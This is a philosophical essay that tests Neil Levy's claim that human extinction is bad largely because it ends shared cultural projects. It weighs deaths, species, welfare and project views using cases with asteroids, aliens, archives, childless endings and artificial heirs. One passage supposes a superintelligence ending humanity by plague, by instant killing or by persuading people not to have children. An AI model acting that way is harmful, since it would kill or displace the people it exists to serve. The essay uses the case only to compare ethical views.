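# Is human extinction bad if successors carry on our projects?

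## What could be bad about the end of humanity

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres writes that almost nobody in the West before the nineteenth century thought humanity could die out. One reason was belief in the Great Chain of Being, in which God's perfection guarantees that no kind of creature ever disappears. Another was the Christian teaching that the end of the world leads to eternal life. Torres uses "existential ethics" to mean the study of whether extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong, and dates systematic work on the wider range of answers to about 2015.

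The familiar reasons for thinking human extinction would be bad are that people would die and that future generations would never live. In the Uehiro Centre blog post *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, the philosopher Neil Levy suggests that much of the harm lies in ending what people do together, above all the long cultural conversation to which each generation adds. If he is right, it matters a good deal whether humanity has successors who could continue it. Judging his suggestion requires some care, because "extinction", "humanity" and "bad" each have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

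### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, using the example of two people who agree that human extinction caused by a pandemic would be bad. The first means only that some eight billion people would suffer and die early. The second also objects to the suffering and deaths, but adds that a vast number of future people would never exist, and may think this is much worse. The first replies that nobody can be harmed by never existing.

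Both people think things get worse with each death as the pandemic spreads, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. The first thinks the badness levels off, since no one is left for anything to happen to. The second thinks it increases sharply, because everything the future could have held is lost. Torres concludes that anyone who believes in this sharp increase has a reason to spend on preventing catastrophes that would kill everyone, even at the expense of preventing those that would leave survivors.

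Someone can think being extinct is bad for reasons that have nothing to do with future people. Being extinct rules out many things besides future happiness, including the completion of any work humans left unfinished.

### Who might come after

In ordinary speech, humanity goes extinct when *Homo sapiens* dies out, whether or not anything takes its place. Torres counts at least six senses of "human extinction" and, in Salon (2023), picks out three. Terminal extinction happens if the species dies out forever. Final extinction also requires that there are no successors. In normative extinction there are successors, but they lack some attribute that matters. Torres does not always use these labels the same way. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres made the absence of successors part of terminal extinction, and used "phyletic extinction"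 for the case in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new, posthuman species.

*Extinction without successors* means humanity ends for good and nothing descended from it or built by it remains. *Replacement* means humanity ends but other beings, biological or artificial, take its place. A *successor* is a being that comes after humanity and might continue what humans were doing, whether or not it descends from them.

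Gradual evolution into another species is an awkward case because it would end humanity without a catastrophe or a generation that knows it is the last. One reader who replied to Levy's post put the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 250,000 years, thought it reasonable to expect a different species within the next million or so, and saw no reason to fight the change. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns supposes that most scholars of existential risk would feel the same, and takes this as a sign that the species is not really what they want to preserve.

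The best-known definition in that field supports her view. Nick Bostrom, who gave "existential risk" its technical sense, wrote in 2002 of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Torres 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). The definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*, and a civilisation of intelligent machines that began on Earth could count as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so it already leaves room for successors. It leaves no obvious room for aliens, however much human culture they adopted. Bostrom kept the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in 2013 and added that ceasing to be *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, depending on what humans change into. Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, likewise extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agent that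 humans might give rise to.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would have ended in a world of machines, even if they could do everything humans do. On her definition, humanity could also end while the species survives. She imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, leaving humans alive but without science, art or complex language.

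Which definition is right may depend on one's view of what is worth keeping. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a distant future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and still much like human minds. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will ask how closely those minds resemble people today. Someone who wants good values to govern the future may accept very alien descendants, as long as they became alien for good reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that anyone who adopts the broader usage, which lets successors preserve humanity's prospects, has to say what makes those successors continuous with humanity. Until that is settled, two people can agree that human extinction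 must be avoided while one of them wants to save *Homo sapiens* and the other, as Torres observes, would welcome its replacement by something better.

### Why one person's death might be bad

Levy approaches the end of humanity through the death of an individual, which philosophers have debated for much longer. Three positions in that debate are relevant.

The oldest answer is that death is not bad for the person who dies. Epicurus argues in *Letter to Menoeceus* that good and evil require awareness, and that death is the loss of all awareness. Death has not arrived while a person exists, and "when death is come, we are not", so there is no time at which it could be bad for them. If a woman dies in her sleep without pain or warning, her family grieves, but on this reasoning nothing bad has happened to her. The argument concerns only being dead, so the pain of dying is still bad.

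In *Death*, Thomas Nagel (1970) grants the Epicurean worry that death can seem to remove the person who would suffer the loss. According to Oxford University Press's summary, he answers that death is bad because it deprives a person of the good that life is, not because it is a positive evil, and that a misfortune need not be experienced at the time. For example, a man whose friends betray him for years without his finding out is unlucky, though he never feels it.

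According to the usual form of the deprivation account, as Mogensen states it, a death harms the person who dies to the extent that her life would have been better had she not died then. Suppose a young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. Her death is bad because she loses decades of life. But how bad it seems depends on what we imagine happening instead. If the crash had been just short of fatal, she might have lived a few weeks in terrible condition and then died, and compared with that, her actual death would hardly seem tragic. Jeff McMahan, whose case this is, proposes imagining that the crash never happened and that her past was otherwise the same.

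The third position comes from Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case". According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), Williams argued that, other things being equal, death is bad for the person who dies, and that living forever would be intolerable. Only the first claim matters here, and it rests on what he called categorical desires. Pomona College's course notes *Williams on immortality* distinguish these, which can be satisfied only by getting the thing desired, from desires that can also be dealt with by losing them. Hunger is an ordinary desire because either a meal or a loss of appetite ends it. A composer's desire to finish her symphony is categorical. If she dies halfway through, the desire ends but the symphony is still unfinished, and her death is bad because it defeats something she was living for.

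Nagel and Williams both reject Epicurus's conclusion, and in most real deaths they would count many of the same losses, but they disagree about what makes death bad. For Nagel, death deprives the composer of any good she would have had, including pleasures she never thought about. For Williams, it harms her by frustrating only the desires she already had. Only Williams's account raises the question of whether someone else could remedy the harm. If she wanted the symphony to be finished, a gifted pupil could give her what she wanted after her death, but nobody could if she wanted to finish it herself.

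### From one death to the end of everyone

Each position has a counterpart for the species, though none carries over without adjustment.

Of the arguments about death, Epicurus's is the easiest to apply to extinction. Once everyone is gone, there is nobody for whom their absence could be bad, so being extinct is nothing to fear, whatever one thinks of the process of going extinct.

Extinction would deprive the people alive at the time of the rest of their lives, so Nagel's point would apply to each of eight billion people. The people who would have been born later never had a life to be cut short. Anyone who thinks their absence matters has to claim that the world is worse without them even though no particular person is worse off. Mogensen assumes a notion of goodness that permits this claim, because he ranks whole possible histories of the world from no individual's point of view. McMahan's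 advice about the bus also applies here. To judge what humanity would lose to an asteroid, we imagine no asteroid, rather than one that leaves a few starving survivors who die a year later. This is harder for a slow cause such as climate change, because part of the warming has already happened and imagining it away would mean rewriting the past.

Levy starts from the frustration of projects. In reply to the reader who had raised evolution, he asked why, if death harms individuals partly by arbitrarily ending their projects, the same should not be true of collective projects. He added that this does not require humanity to be a giant person with wishes of its own. Someone who believes that only individuals exist can still recognise that they do some things together. A *collective project* is an activity with a point that many people share and that can outlast each of them; science is the standard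 example.

Four views of extinction come out of this.

- On the *deaths view*, extinction is bad only through the deaths and suffering of the people who undergo it. A childless ending, in which everyone freely stops having children and lives out a full life, would therefore not be bad.
- On the *species view*, the end of humanity is bad as such, whatever follows it. Wise and happy successors might make up for the loss, but a loss there would be.
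- On the *welfare view*, extinction is bad because nobody gets to live the good lives that the future could have held. How bad it is depends on how many such lives there would have been and how good, and successors with good lives of their own could fill the gap.
- On the *project account*, extinction is bad largely because, and to the extent that, it stops ongoing collective human projects. Where a successor carries those projects on, that part of the badness does not arise.

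Levy claims in the last of these that the stopping of projects "largely" explains the harm, which is compatible with it also being terrible that billions of people would die in pain. The deaths view is more exclusive because it includes the word "only". The species view and the welfare view each allow for other sources of badness, and a person might well hold both.

The deaths view and the species view can both be called *death-focused*, since one is about people dying and the other about the species dying. Levy's proposal is a rival to both. But they are separate claims, and an argument against one may not count against the other. If the childless ending would be a great loss, that is a reason to reject the deaths view, because nobody in that story suffers or dies early. It also gives some support to the species view, because humanity does end. If it would be no loss at all for *Homo sapiens*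 to evolve slowly into something else, that counts against the species view but is what the deaths view implies. The same is true of Levy's imagined future in which humans interbreed with aliens until no humans are left.

### Bad and wrong

All four views are about whether extinction would be bad, which is a different question from whether it would be wrong to cause or allow it. If an asteroid that nobody could have deflected killed everyone, no one would be wronged, however bad the result. The childless ending might also be a very great loss without involving any wrongdoing, if people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to have children. But a government that secretly sterilised the whole population would act wrongly even if a world without humans were no worse than this one.

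Mogensen separates what is bad from what is wrong by confining himself to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. He assumes that the goodness of outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, and leaves open what else does. Consequentialists think nothing else does, so for them a finding about badness mostly settles what is right. It settles much less for anyone who also believes in rights, promises or duties to the dead.

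"Bad" is also ambiguous. One philosopher who took a survey on extinction advertised on the Daily Nous page complained about an item asking whether a world without humanity would be good. That could mean better than nothing at all, or better than a world with humanity in it. Mogensen makes the second kind of comparison. He takes two histories with the same past, one in which humans die out by a certain date and one in which they do not, and asks which is better. Whether human history as a whole has been worth it is a separate question, and a person could be pessimistic about that and still think that ending it now would make things worse.

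## The asteroid and the aliens

Levy published his post in September 2014. He took the question from a panel at Sydney's Festival of Dangerous Ideas, probably the one listed in AusStage, a database of Australian performances, as *Human Existence Doesn't Matter (and What is it Anyhow?)*. Rebecca Newberger Goldstein, Francesca Minerva and Huw Price spoke on that panel at the Sydney Opera House on 30 August that year. Levy thought the question was topical because climate change might end human life by setting off wars over scarce resources, though it had no realistic chance of ending life on Earth. In his argument, he used invented cases to consider which ways of dying out seem worse than others.

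### Four ways for humanity to end

In the *asteroid case*, a large asteroid hits the Earth 300 years from now. The impact causes immediate devastation, and the survivors die off during a long winter. In the *interbreeding case*, humans meet space-faring aliens and have children with them until no humans remain. Levy thinks the interbreeding case is clearly far preferable. He then supposes that the asteroid instead kills everyone instantly and painlessly. He says the interbreeding case is still far preferable to this *painless asteroid*.

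Levy's last case, the *archive case*, involves no interbreeding. Humanity dies out, perhaps because of an asteroid, but alien archaeologists later visit the Earth and recover our knowledge and culture from libraries and computer networks. Their discoveries become part of a cultural conversation that spans the galaxy. Levy does not think extinction would be a catastrophe in this case, though his intuition is that it would be better if humanity itself joined the conversation.

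His ranking, from best to worst, is therefore the interbreeding case, the archive case, the painless asteroid and the asteroid case. He never directly compares the archive case with the painless asteroid, but their order is fairly clear because he regards the archive case, and not the painless asteroid, as free of catastrophe.

Levy's short descriptions leave out a good deal. He does not say when the interbreeding starts or how long it takes, so humans might last much longer in that case than in the others. He also does not say whether everyone involved is willing. Iain, a commenter on the Uehiro Centre post, remarked that forced breeding would be a different matter. The natural reading is that the merger is peaceful and that people live out their lives.

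The date of the asteroid also matters, although Levy does not explain why he chose it. An asteroid 300 years from now would kill nobody alive today, so a reader who prefers the aliens is not trying to save herself or her children. Her preference is therefore less likely to come from fear of her own death.

All the successors in Levy's cases are aliens. The blogger at Afflictor added the possibility of silicon-based successors when introducing an excerpt from the post, asking about replacement by a "carbon- or silicon-based life-form". The interbreeding case only makes sense with biological partners, but the archive case could also involve machines, since a machine could in principle read a library.

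Levy also leaves the word "project" undefined. In *Downshifting and meaning in life*, an earlier paper about individual lives, he took projects to be activities with a particular structure that aim at goods beyond ourselves. He found them in a certain kind of work, and thought that friendship and family give life meaning but lack the structure that makes a life "superlatively meaningful". If he means the same thing in the post, an asteroid would stop projects such as scientific research and political reform, and the end of family life would be a different kind of loss. But he finishes by speaking of a cultural conversation, with "culture" in its broadest sense, and that could include almost anything people pass on to each other.

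### The argument step by step

The main argument in the Uehiro Centre post has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The interbreeding case is far better than the asteroid case.
2. The interbreeding case is also far better than the painless asteroid.
3. Humanity comes to an end in all of these cases.
4. What differs between them is whether our projects continue.
5. So the ending of our projects accounts for much of the harm in human extinction.

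The first two premises are judgements that Levy expects his readers to share. They show that suffering cannot be the only thing that makes the asteroid worse, because the asteroid is still worse when nobody suffers.

Premise 3 depends on what "humanity" means, and for Finneron-Burns that depends on what we value about humans. Someone who values human culture most, and defines humanity accordingly, could deny that humanity ends in the interbreeding case. They would say that Levy has compared extinction with survival, so it is unsurprising that survival seems better. The premise is easiest to defend if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, which fits Levy's remark that humanity dies out and a new species takes its place.

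The step to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a claim because it would explain the facts better than its rivals would. A man who comes home to an open door and a missing television concludes that there has been a burglary. He is probably right, but his brother may have borrowed the television and forgotten to lock up. Similarly, the continuation of our projects would explain why the interbreeding case seems so much better than the painless asteroid, but whether it is the best explanation depends on what else could explain this. Levy does not claim in premise 4 that projects are the *only* difference between the two cases, and they are not, so another difference might be the better explanation.

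He draws conclusions of different strengths from the same cases. At one point he takes them to suggest that the end of humanity does not matter to us in itself, so long as our projects are not in vain, which goes too far. Suppose two houses burn down, and the family photographs survive one of the fires. Everyone would prefer the fire that spared the photographs. This shows that the photographs matter, but not that the houses don't. Similarly, humanity ends in both the asteroid case and the interbreeding case, so its ending cannot explain why one is better than the other, but it might still be very bad in both.

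By the end of the post, Levy claims only that the stopping of the cultural conversation accounts for "a great deal of the harm". In his reply to Iain, he makes a still weaker claim, which is much easier to defend. He says only that the loss of collective projects "has some weight", and allows that the suffering in a realistic catastrophe may be more significant.

A preference between the two endings also shows only how far apart they are, not how bad either is. To judge the harm that an asteroid does, we should compare it with no asteroid, as with McMahan's bus. But the interbreeding case also includes goods that humanity has never had, such as contact with other intelligent life and a place in a civilisation that travels between the stars. Someone who thinks this would be wonderful may strongly prefer it to the asteroid, partly because she prefers it to an ordinary human future as well.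 That part of her preference has nothing to do with the harm of extinction.

### What differs between the cases

The four cases compare as follows on five features that might matter. "Later lives" are lives that exist after the last human and would not have existed without humans. The entries for the interbreeding case are for a peaceful merger.

| Case | Early deaths | Suffering | Later lives | Descent from us | Projects continued |
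|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Painless asteroid | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Interbreeding | No | No | Yes | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Archive | Yes, if an asteroid is the cause | Not stated | No | No | Yes, by others |

The asteroid case and the interbreeding case differ in all five columns. If the asteroid kills painlessly, four differences remain: in the interbreeding case nobody dies early, there are later lives, those who live them descend from us, and our projects continue. Any of these could explain a preference for the aliens over the painless asteroid, so that preference cannot by itself show that projects matter.

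Each of the other differences suggests its own explanation. Iain thought the asteroid was worse because it harms actual people. Someone who holds the welfare view will point to the later lives. Descent might matter too. People often care whether their families continue, whatever their grandchildren go on to do, and may feel something similar about humanity.

Another version of the interbreeding case would be a better test. In this version, the aliens have no interest in anything human, and the children of mixed couples grow up entirely in the aliens' culture. After a few centuries, nobody knows a human language or song, and nobody is working on anything humans began. Nobody has died early or suffered, and our descendants are living good lives. This case differs from Levy's only in the last column of the table.

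Most people would probably feel that something important had been lost in this variant, but it seems much less bad than the painless asteroid. If so, the other three differences account for a large part of the gap between the painless asteroid and Levy's interbreeding case, and the variant supports "some weight" much better than "a great deal". Someone who found the variant nearly as bad as the painless asteroid would have good reason to accept Levy's stronger claim.

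### What the archive case adds

Comparing the painless asteroid with the archive case, both of which are in Levy's text, is better than the comparison he starts with. Suppose the asteroid in the archive case is also painless. Then both cases involve the same deaths, no suffering and no surviving descendants. But in the archive case, alien archaeologists find our libraries, which would otherwise lie in ruins for good, and mathematicians on another planet start work on a problem that humans never solved. If the archive case is better, the reason can hardly be deaths, suffering or descent.

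Even this pair is not perfectly matched, because the aliens benefit from the archive. Someone who cares only about welfare could say that the archive case is better because it makes the aliens' lives more interesting, as finding a beautiful coral reef would. To rule this out, we could suppose that the aliens would otherwise have dug on another planet and enjoyed it just as much. If the archive case still seems better, that is good evidence that the fate of human projects matters in itself.

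Levy says little about how much better the archive case seems, which is the more important question. His claim that extinction would not be a catastrophe in that case is hard to accept if it means that nothing terrible has happened, since an asteroid may have killed everyone on Earth. It makes more sense as a claim about what Torres calls Being Extinct: the deaths are just as terrible, but the absence of humans afterwards is no longer a further disaster. Many people may not accept even that. When a ship sinks with all its passengers and a manuscript washes ashore, we are glad to have the manuscript, but the news is hardly any better. Someone who feels the same way about the archive will conclude that projects account for only a little of the harm. Levy needs the archive case to be much better than the painless asteroid, and his only support for this is his own reaction.

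He also makes a concession when he ranks the archive case below the interbreeding case. In both cases, human culture joins a wider conversation. If all that mattered was whether our projects continued, and they continued equally well in both cases, neither case would be worse. So either something else matters too, or the projects continue less well in the archive case.

Levy could take the second option, that the archive case is worse because it saves less of what we were doing, and keep his whole account. Archaeologists can pick up a proof from a journal, but a craft learned by working alongside others might die with its last practitioner. Nobody would be doing anything with human culture for perhaps thousands of years, either. If he takes the first option, he has to accept that people's deaths, or their descendants' absence, also make extinction worse. He could still say that projects account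 for "a great deal" of the harm, but not that what matters is whether our projects are in vain rather than whether humanity ends.

We cannot tell from the post which he would choose. He does not say whether anyone suffers in the archive case. If the asteroid is an ordinary one, the suffering it causes could alone explain why he likes that case less.

### Comparing futures without a common witness

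One reader of the Uehiro Centre post doubted that anyone could make comparisons like these. The reader argued that someone judging whether humanity's projects had been in vain would have to use standards that humans could understand. But if the projects stop because humanity has disappeared, whoever assesses them will not be human, and their standards might not make sense to us.

Levy replied that we can make the assessment now, in imagination, so nobody has to be there. We do this whenever we decide whether to accept a job offer, buy a house or order a particular meal. We imagine the outcomes and judge which is better, and we generally do it well. Imagination has its limits, he said, but anyone who rejects the comparison on those grounds alone will end up doubting many ordinary judgements too.

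The reader accepted the method for everyday choices but not for distant futures. The reader argued that something can be good only if it is good for someone, and that what is good for them depends on what they are like. The person who orders a salad will be much the same person when it arrives, but in the interbreeding case, the beings who live with the outcome may have quite different bodies and needs from ours. Over a long enough series of such changes, the reader argued, we lose any fixed scale for comparing futures. We could compare them only if the same observer were present in every future and were enough like a human being for good and bad to mean the same thing throughout. Without such an observer, the reader suggested, it would be better to set distant futures aside and ask whether humanity's projects are valuable for their own sake today.

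In his answer, Levy distinguished describing a being from evaluating its life. Whether a being has projects is a descriptive question. The claim that a meaningful life requires projects is evaluative, but we can apply it to a being we know little about. If the being believes that its life could be meaningful without projects, either it is mistaken or it is not the kind of being whose life can have meaning. Levy agreed that a thing is good only if it is good for someone, but he thought that for some goods we can tell whether more would be better without knowing much about who receives them. The reader replied that he needed more.

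The objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the standards must come from whoever exists at the time. Levy is asking which future *we* have reason to prefer, so people alive now can apply one set of standards to every case. Someone writing a will similarly compares futures she won't live to see.

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May considers a similar objection, that the end of human practices would be a loss only from a human viewpoint, which would disappear with us. He accepts this, but answers that we also ask from that viewpoint whether extinction would be a tragedy, since philosophy is a human practice too. This is a better reply than Levy's about the salad because it explains why we never needed a witness, whereas someone could respond to Levy's comparison with everyday choices that distant futures are much stranger.

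However, Levy agrees that a thing is good only if it is good for someone, and this raises a problem for him. By the same reasoning, a thing should be bad only if it is bad for someone, and after the painless asteroid there is nobody for whom the end of science could be bad. His most natural answer is that it is bad for the people who took part in science, just as Williams could say an unfinished symphony is bad for the composer who died halfway through. Many of those people will have died centuries before the asteroid, so Levy would have to say that events can harm people long after their deaths, which is much further from Epicurus than anything he says in the post.

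### Intuitions about remote cases

In the same exchange, Levy also raised the objection, held by some philosophers, that our reactions to cases like his are highly unreliable because the cases are so far from anything our minds evolved to deal with. Similarly, untrained intuition about physics is good enough for throwing a stone but quite misleading about a satellite. Levy said that he took the criticism seriously, but that "we are stuck with this kind of methodology" for questions like this one. That may be true, but the method could still be unreliable.

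Elizabeth Harman's *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015), which defends arguing from judgements about cases, separates doubts about whether a premise is true from doubts about whether we are justified in believing it. Harman treats the complaint that some cases are too far-fetched as a doubt about justification. Applied to Levy, this complaint gives us a reason to be less confident that the painless asteroid would be worse than merging with aliens, but it does not show that the asteroid would be no worse.

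How much confidence Levy needs depends on how he uses the cases. In a reply to a critic of invented examples, Stoner and Swartwood focus on examples that serve as counterexamples to a particular belief. The interbreeding case can serve as one against the belief that any end of humanity would be a catastrophe. One clear exception refutes that belief, whatever makes it an exception. But Levy also uses his cases to explain *why* extinction is bad and to suggest how much of the badness comes from lost projects. For that he has to rely on small differences between remote cases and on how large those differences feel, and our reactions are probably least trustworthy there.

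In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was bigger between the first two outcomes or the last two. Only 23 per cent chose the last two, the answer that implies extinction is much worse than a catastrophe humanity could recover from.

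Other participants answered the same question about different versions of the scenario. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, 47 per cent chose the difference between 80 per cent and everyone. The figure was 50 per cent among participants reminded to think about the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent among those told that survivors would eventually build a utopia. The American results went in the same direction, though the effect of sterilisation was smaller and not statistically significant.

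These changes were not necessarily irrational, since people who learn that the future would be wonderful have a good reason to think its loss would be worse. But the reminder about long-term consequences doubled the proportion even though it contained little that participants could not have worked out themselves. People's first reactions to extinction evidently depend a good deal on what the description brings to mind. This matters for Levy because his archive case draws attention to libraries and galactic conversation and includes very little about the dead. The utopia description also had the same fault as his first pair of cases. In it, survivors would be happy and extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the result does not show how much people cared about the culture.

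Schubert and colleagues also asked people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of the 28 given no extra information and 35 of the 37 who read about the utopia thought the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying was greater. Their answers depended much less on the extra information than the public's did. This might be because they had thought harder about extinction, but people may also take up the cause because they already see extinction this way.

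A more recent survey comes closer to Levy's claim. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked American participants to rate the strength of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly, along with the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. In another of their surveys, participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. This fits Levy's view that removing the suffering does not remove all the harm.

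It is weaker evidence for his view that lost projects account for much of what remains. "Progress" might equally mean scientific knowledge or longer and more comfortable lives, and participants chose from reasons the researchers had written. About a quarter of the Americans also said that extinction within the next hundred years would be neither good nor bad. Neither survey included successors of any kind, so we do not know how many people would share Levy's preference for the aliens, or his view that a rescued library would make such a difference.

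## Whether deaths and suffering explain the loss

The simplest reason to prefer Levy's aliens to his asteroid is that the asteroid kills people. Iain, commenting on the Uehiro Centre post, thought this reason was enough. Iain argued that an asteroid is bad for actual people, who have projects and desires and might suffer as humanity dies out, whereas people who had children with the aliens would presumably enjoy it. An asteroid due to hit next Tuesday would be bad for the humans alive now, but Iain would struggle to weep for the species as well, and thought it a bit self-important of humans to see things differently.

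Levy found two harms in this objection. One was suffering, which he had already removed by supposing that the asteroid kills painlessly. The other was that people die with their own strivings unfinished. He replied that if this counts as a harm, the interruption of collective projects should too.

This reply is incomplete, because a woman of forty killed painlessly by an asteroid would still lose the second half of her life. So Iain can prefer the aliens without caring about any collective project. Iain could also accept Levy's point about shared work and keep the objection. If an unfinished novel is bad for the novelist, unfinished science may be bad for the scientists, but that would be another harm to actual people.

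The two clearly disagree only about a case in which nobody dies early but something shared still ends. Levy wrote in the same reply that if every individual had an "ecstatic death at a great age", it might not be bad for any of them, but there would still be some loss in everyone's dying that way.

### How much the deaths view can explain

Extinction is an enormous loss even on the deaths view, which can seem to make light of it by implying that the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths and suffering involved. If eight billion people each lost forty years, they would lose 320 billion years of life in total.

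The last people might also suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not. In a war or an epidemic, people take comfort in thinking that their children, or at least their country, will survive. People waiting for the asteroid would not have that comfort. Torres includes among the key concepts of existential ethics the idea that catastrophes causing extinction differ from others in kind, not just in degree. On the deaths view, any such difference has to lie in what people go through, and the despair of knowing that nobody will come after them might be one such difference.

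Another attraction of the deaths view is that its defenders don't have to explain how there can be a loss that nobody suffers. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Extinction Risk and Population Ethics*, observes that extinction, apart from the suffering on the way, seems "in one clear sense victimless". Extinction prevents the people who would have enjoyed the missing well-being from ever existing. Greaves sets this against the thought that a vast amount of well-being would be lost. Defenders of the deaths view think the absence of victims settles the matter.

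Their implications also don't depend on what "humanity" means, which is an advantage when the successors are machines. An artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, might bring about the end of *Homo sapiens* in several ways. If it used a plague, the deaths view implies that this would be about as bad as a catastrophe could be, because no other could have more victims. If it killed everyone instantly and without warning, a follower of Epicurus would find nothing bad in the result, while someone who accepts the deprivation account would count eight billion harms. The machine might instead persuade people, with honest and good arguments, not to have children. If they then lived out contented lives and the last of them died of old age, the deaths view implies that nothing bad would have happened.

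None of these verdicts would change if we counted the machine as part of humanity. They would also be the same whether the machine spent a million years on mathematics that humans had begun or switched itself off the next day. On the project account, what the machine did next would make a considerable difference.

In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield shows that many of the harms of dying out are not reasons to keep the species going. He describes a climate disaster that leads to famine, war and the collapse of civilisation. We have good reason to spare people this, but we would have the same reason if some humans were going to survive. Prolonging the last human's life would also prolong the species, but only incidentally, because her life would be just as worth prolonging if other people were alive. A defender of the deaths view can accept this, because on that view extinction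 adds nothing to the harms that people suffer.

Handfield then asks whether the length of humanity's future could affect how well someone's life goes, if everything close to that life stayed the same. He thinks it could, and takes his explanation from the philosopher James Lenman, who compares our dismay at imminent extinction to what people feel when they have planned to have children and learn that they can't. Many of the things people are committed to will succeed fully only if later generations continue them. If humanity ends soon, the last generation achieves less than it had reason to hope for.

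Extinction can also harm actual people by making their projects come to very little, even if it neither kills them nor makes them suffer. Someone could die at ninety, never having learned that humanity would end the following year, and still have worked for decades on something that came to very little. Iain's phrase "bad for actual people" therefore covers more than the deaths view does, and someone can agree with Iain without accepting that view.

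Handfield also considers the reply that some generation has to be the last, so delaying extinction only passes the misfortune on. Lenman thinks that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference when extinction happens. Handfield answers that a delay benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last. The people who take its place suffer the misfortune, but the delay does not make them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. He concludes that reasons of this kind always favour keeping the species going a little longer.

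### What the living could object to

In 2017, Finneron-Burns reached a conclusion close to the deaths view, though hers is about whether extinction would be wrong, not whether it would be bad. She used T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The objection has to be about how the principle would affect a person, not whether the world as a whole would be better. For example, a farmer can reject a principle that lets factories upstream poison his well, because he has to drink the water.

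Finneron-Burns considered four reasons for thinking human extinction would be wrong.

1. It would prevent a great many people from being born.
2. It would mean losing the only known form of intelligent life, along with civilisation and intellectual progress.
3. People alive at the time would suffer physically or die early.
4. People alive at the time would suffer psychological trauma.

She argued that, on Scanlon's contractualism, only physical suffering, early death or psychological trauma could make extinction wrong. People who are never born cannot object to anything. The loss of civilisation may make the world poorer, but on this theory that matters only if it burdens somebody, as pain, early death and trauma do.

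Exterminating humanity painlessly would still be wrong, because each victim could object to losing the rest of her life. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody was distressed by what followed, nobody would have grounds to object, so there would be nothing wrong with humanity dying out.

Levy can accept all of this, since something can be bad without being wrong. Contractualism sets the end of civilisation aside because it allows only certain kinds of objection, not because civilisation is worthless. A critic who used Finneron-Burns's argument against Levy would also have to claim that nothing is bad unless somebody could complain about it.

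The trauma itself also needs an explanation. Suppose an astronomer has spent her life measuring a star that changes very slowly, as her teacher did before her. She learns that humanity is about to end and is heartbroken that nobody will take the next measurement. If the distress were the whole problem, a drug that stopped her, and everyone like her, from minding would solve it. But most of us would hesitate to call that a solution, just as we would if a drug stopped a widow from minding her husband's death, since he would still be dead.

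People can be distressed by things that are not really losses. A man might be miserable for a month because his football club changed its colours. So although the astronomer's grief shows that she cares about something besides her own feelings, it does not prove that the end of her work is bad. A theory that counts only her feelings does not yet settle whether she is right to care.

### Taking deaths and projects apart

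In the asteroid case, people die early and their projects stop, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the loss. Two other cases separate the early deaths from the end of the projects.

In the childless ending, everyone freely stops having children. To exclude suffering, we can suppose that simple machines care for the last old people and then shut down. We should also suppose that people have private reasons for not having children, and that most still love science and music and hoped somebody else would have the children. If people had instead lost interest in everything humans used to do, their projects would have been abandoned rather than interrupted, and no desire would have been frustrated, just as none is when someone's hunger passes.

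In the *heirs case*, a burst of radiation kills every human painlessly one night. Artificial successors, which have worked beside human scientists and musicians for years, are unharmed. They carry on the work the next morning, and do it well. The cause is natural, so the case doesn't raise the question of whether anyone could be justified in killing humans to make room for heirs.

The four views give these verdicts.

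| View | Childless ending | Heirs case |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths view | Not bad | Very bad, because of the deaths (unless Epicurus was right) |
| Species view | Bad | Bad |
| Welfare view | Bad, if the missing lives would have been good | Bad only if the heirs' lives add up to less than human lives would have |
| Project account | Bad, because projects stop | Very bad because of the deaths, but with no loss of projects |

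Most people would probably think both endings are bad. If the childless ending is bad at all, the deaths view is false. And if the heirs case is terrible, projects cannot be all that matters, though Levy never quite says they are.

A defender of the deaths view could doubt our reaction to the childless ending. Although we are told that the last people are content, we may still picture empty schools and a lonely old man with nobody to talk to, and perhaps the ending seems bad only because of this imagined unhappiness. This may be partly right, since we can't always control what we imagine. But people who try hard to picture a cheerful last generation often still feel that something is lost when the last of them dies, much as neighbours can be sorry when a couple retires and closes a restaurant that has been in the family for two centuries.

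Even so, the childless ending does not favor Levy's view over the species view or the welfare view, because they also imply that it is bad. Now suppose that the last humans in this case grow old among artificial successors who take over their laboratories and orchestras. If that removes most of the sense of loss, the end of *Homo sapiens* was not the main problem. But the successors' good lives might make the difference, rather than the work they continue.

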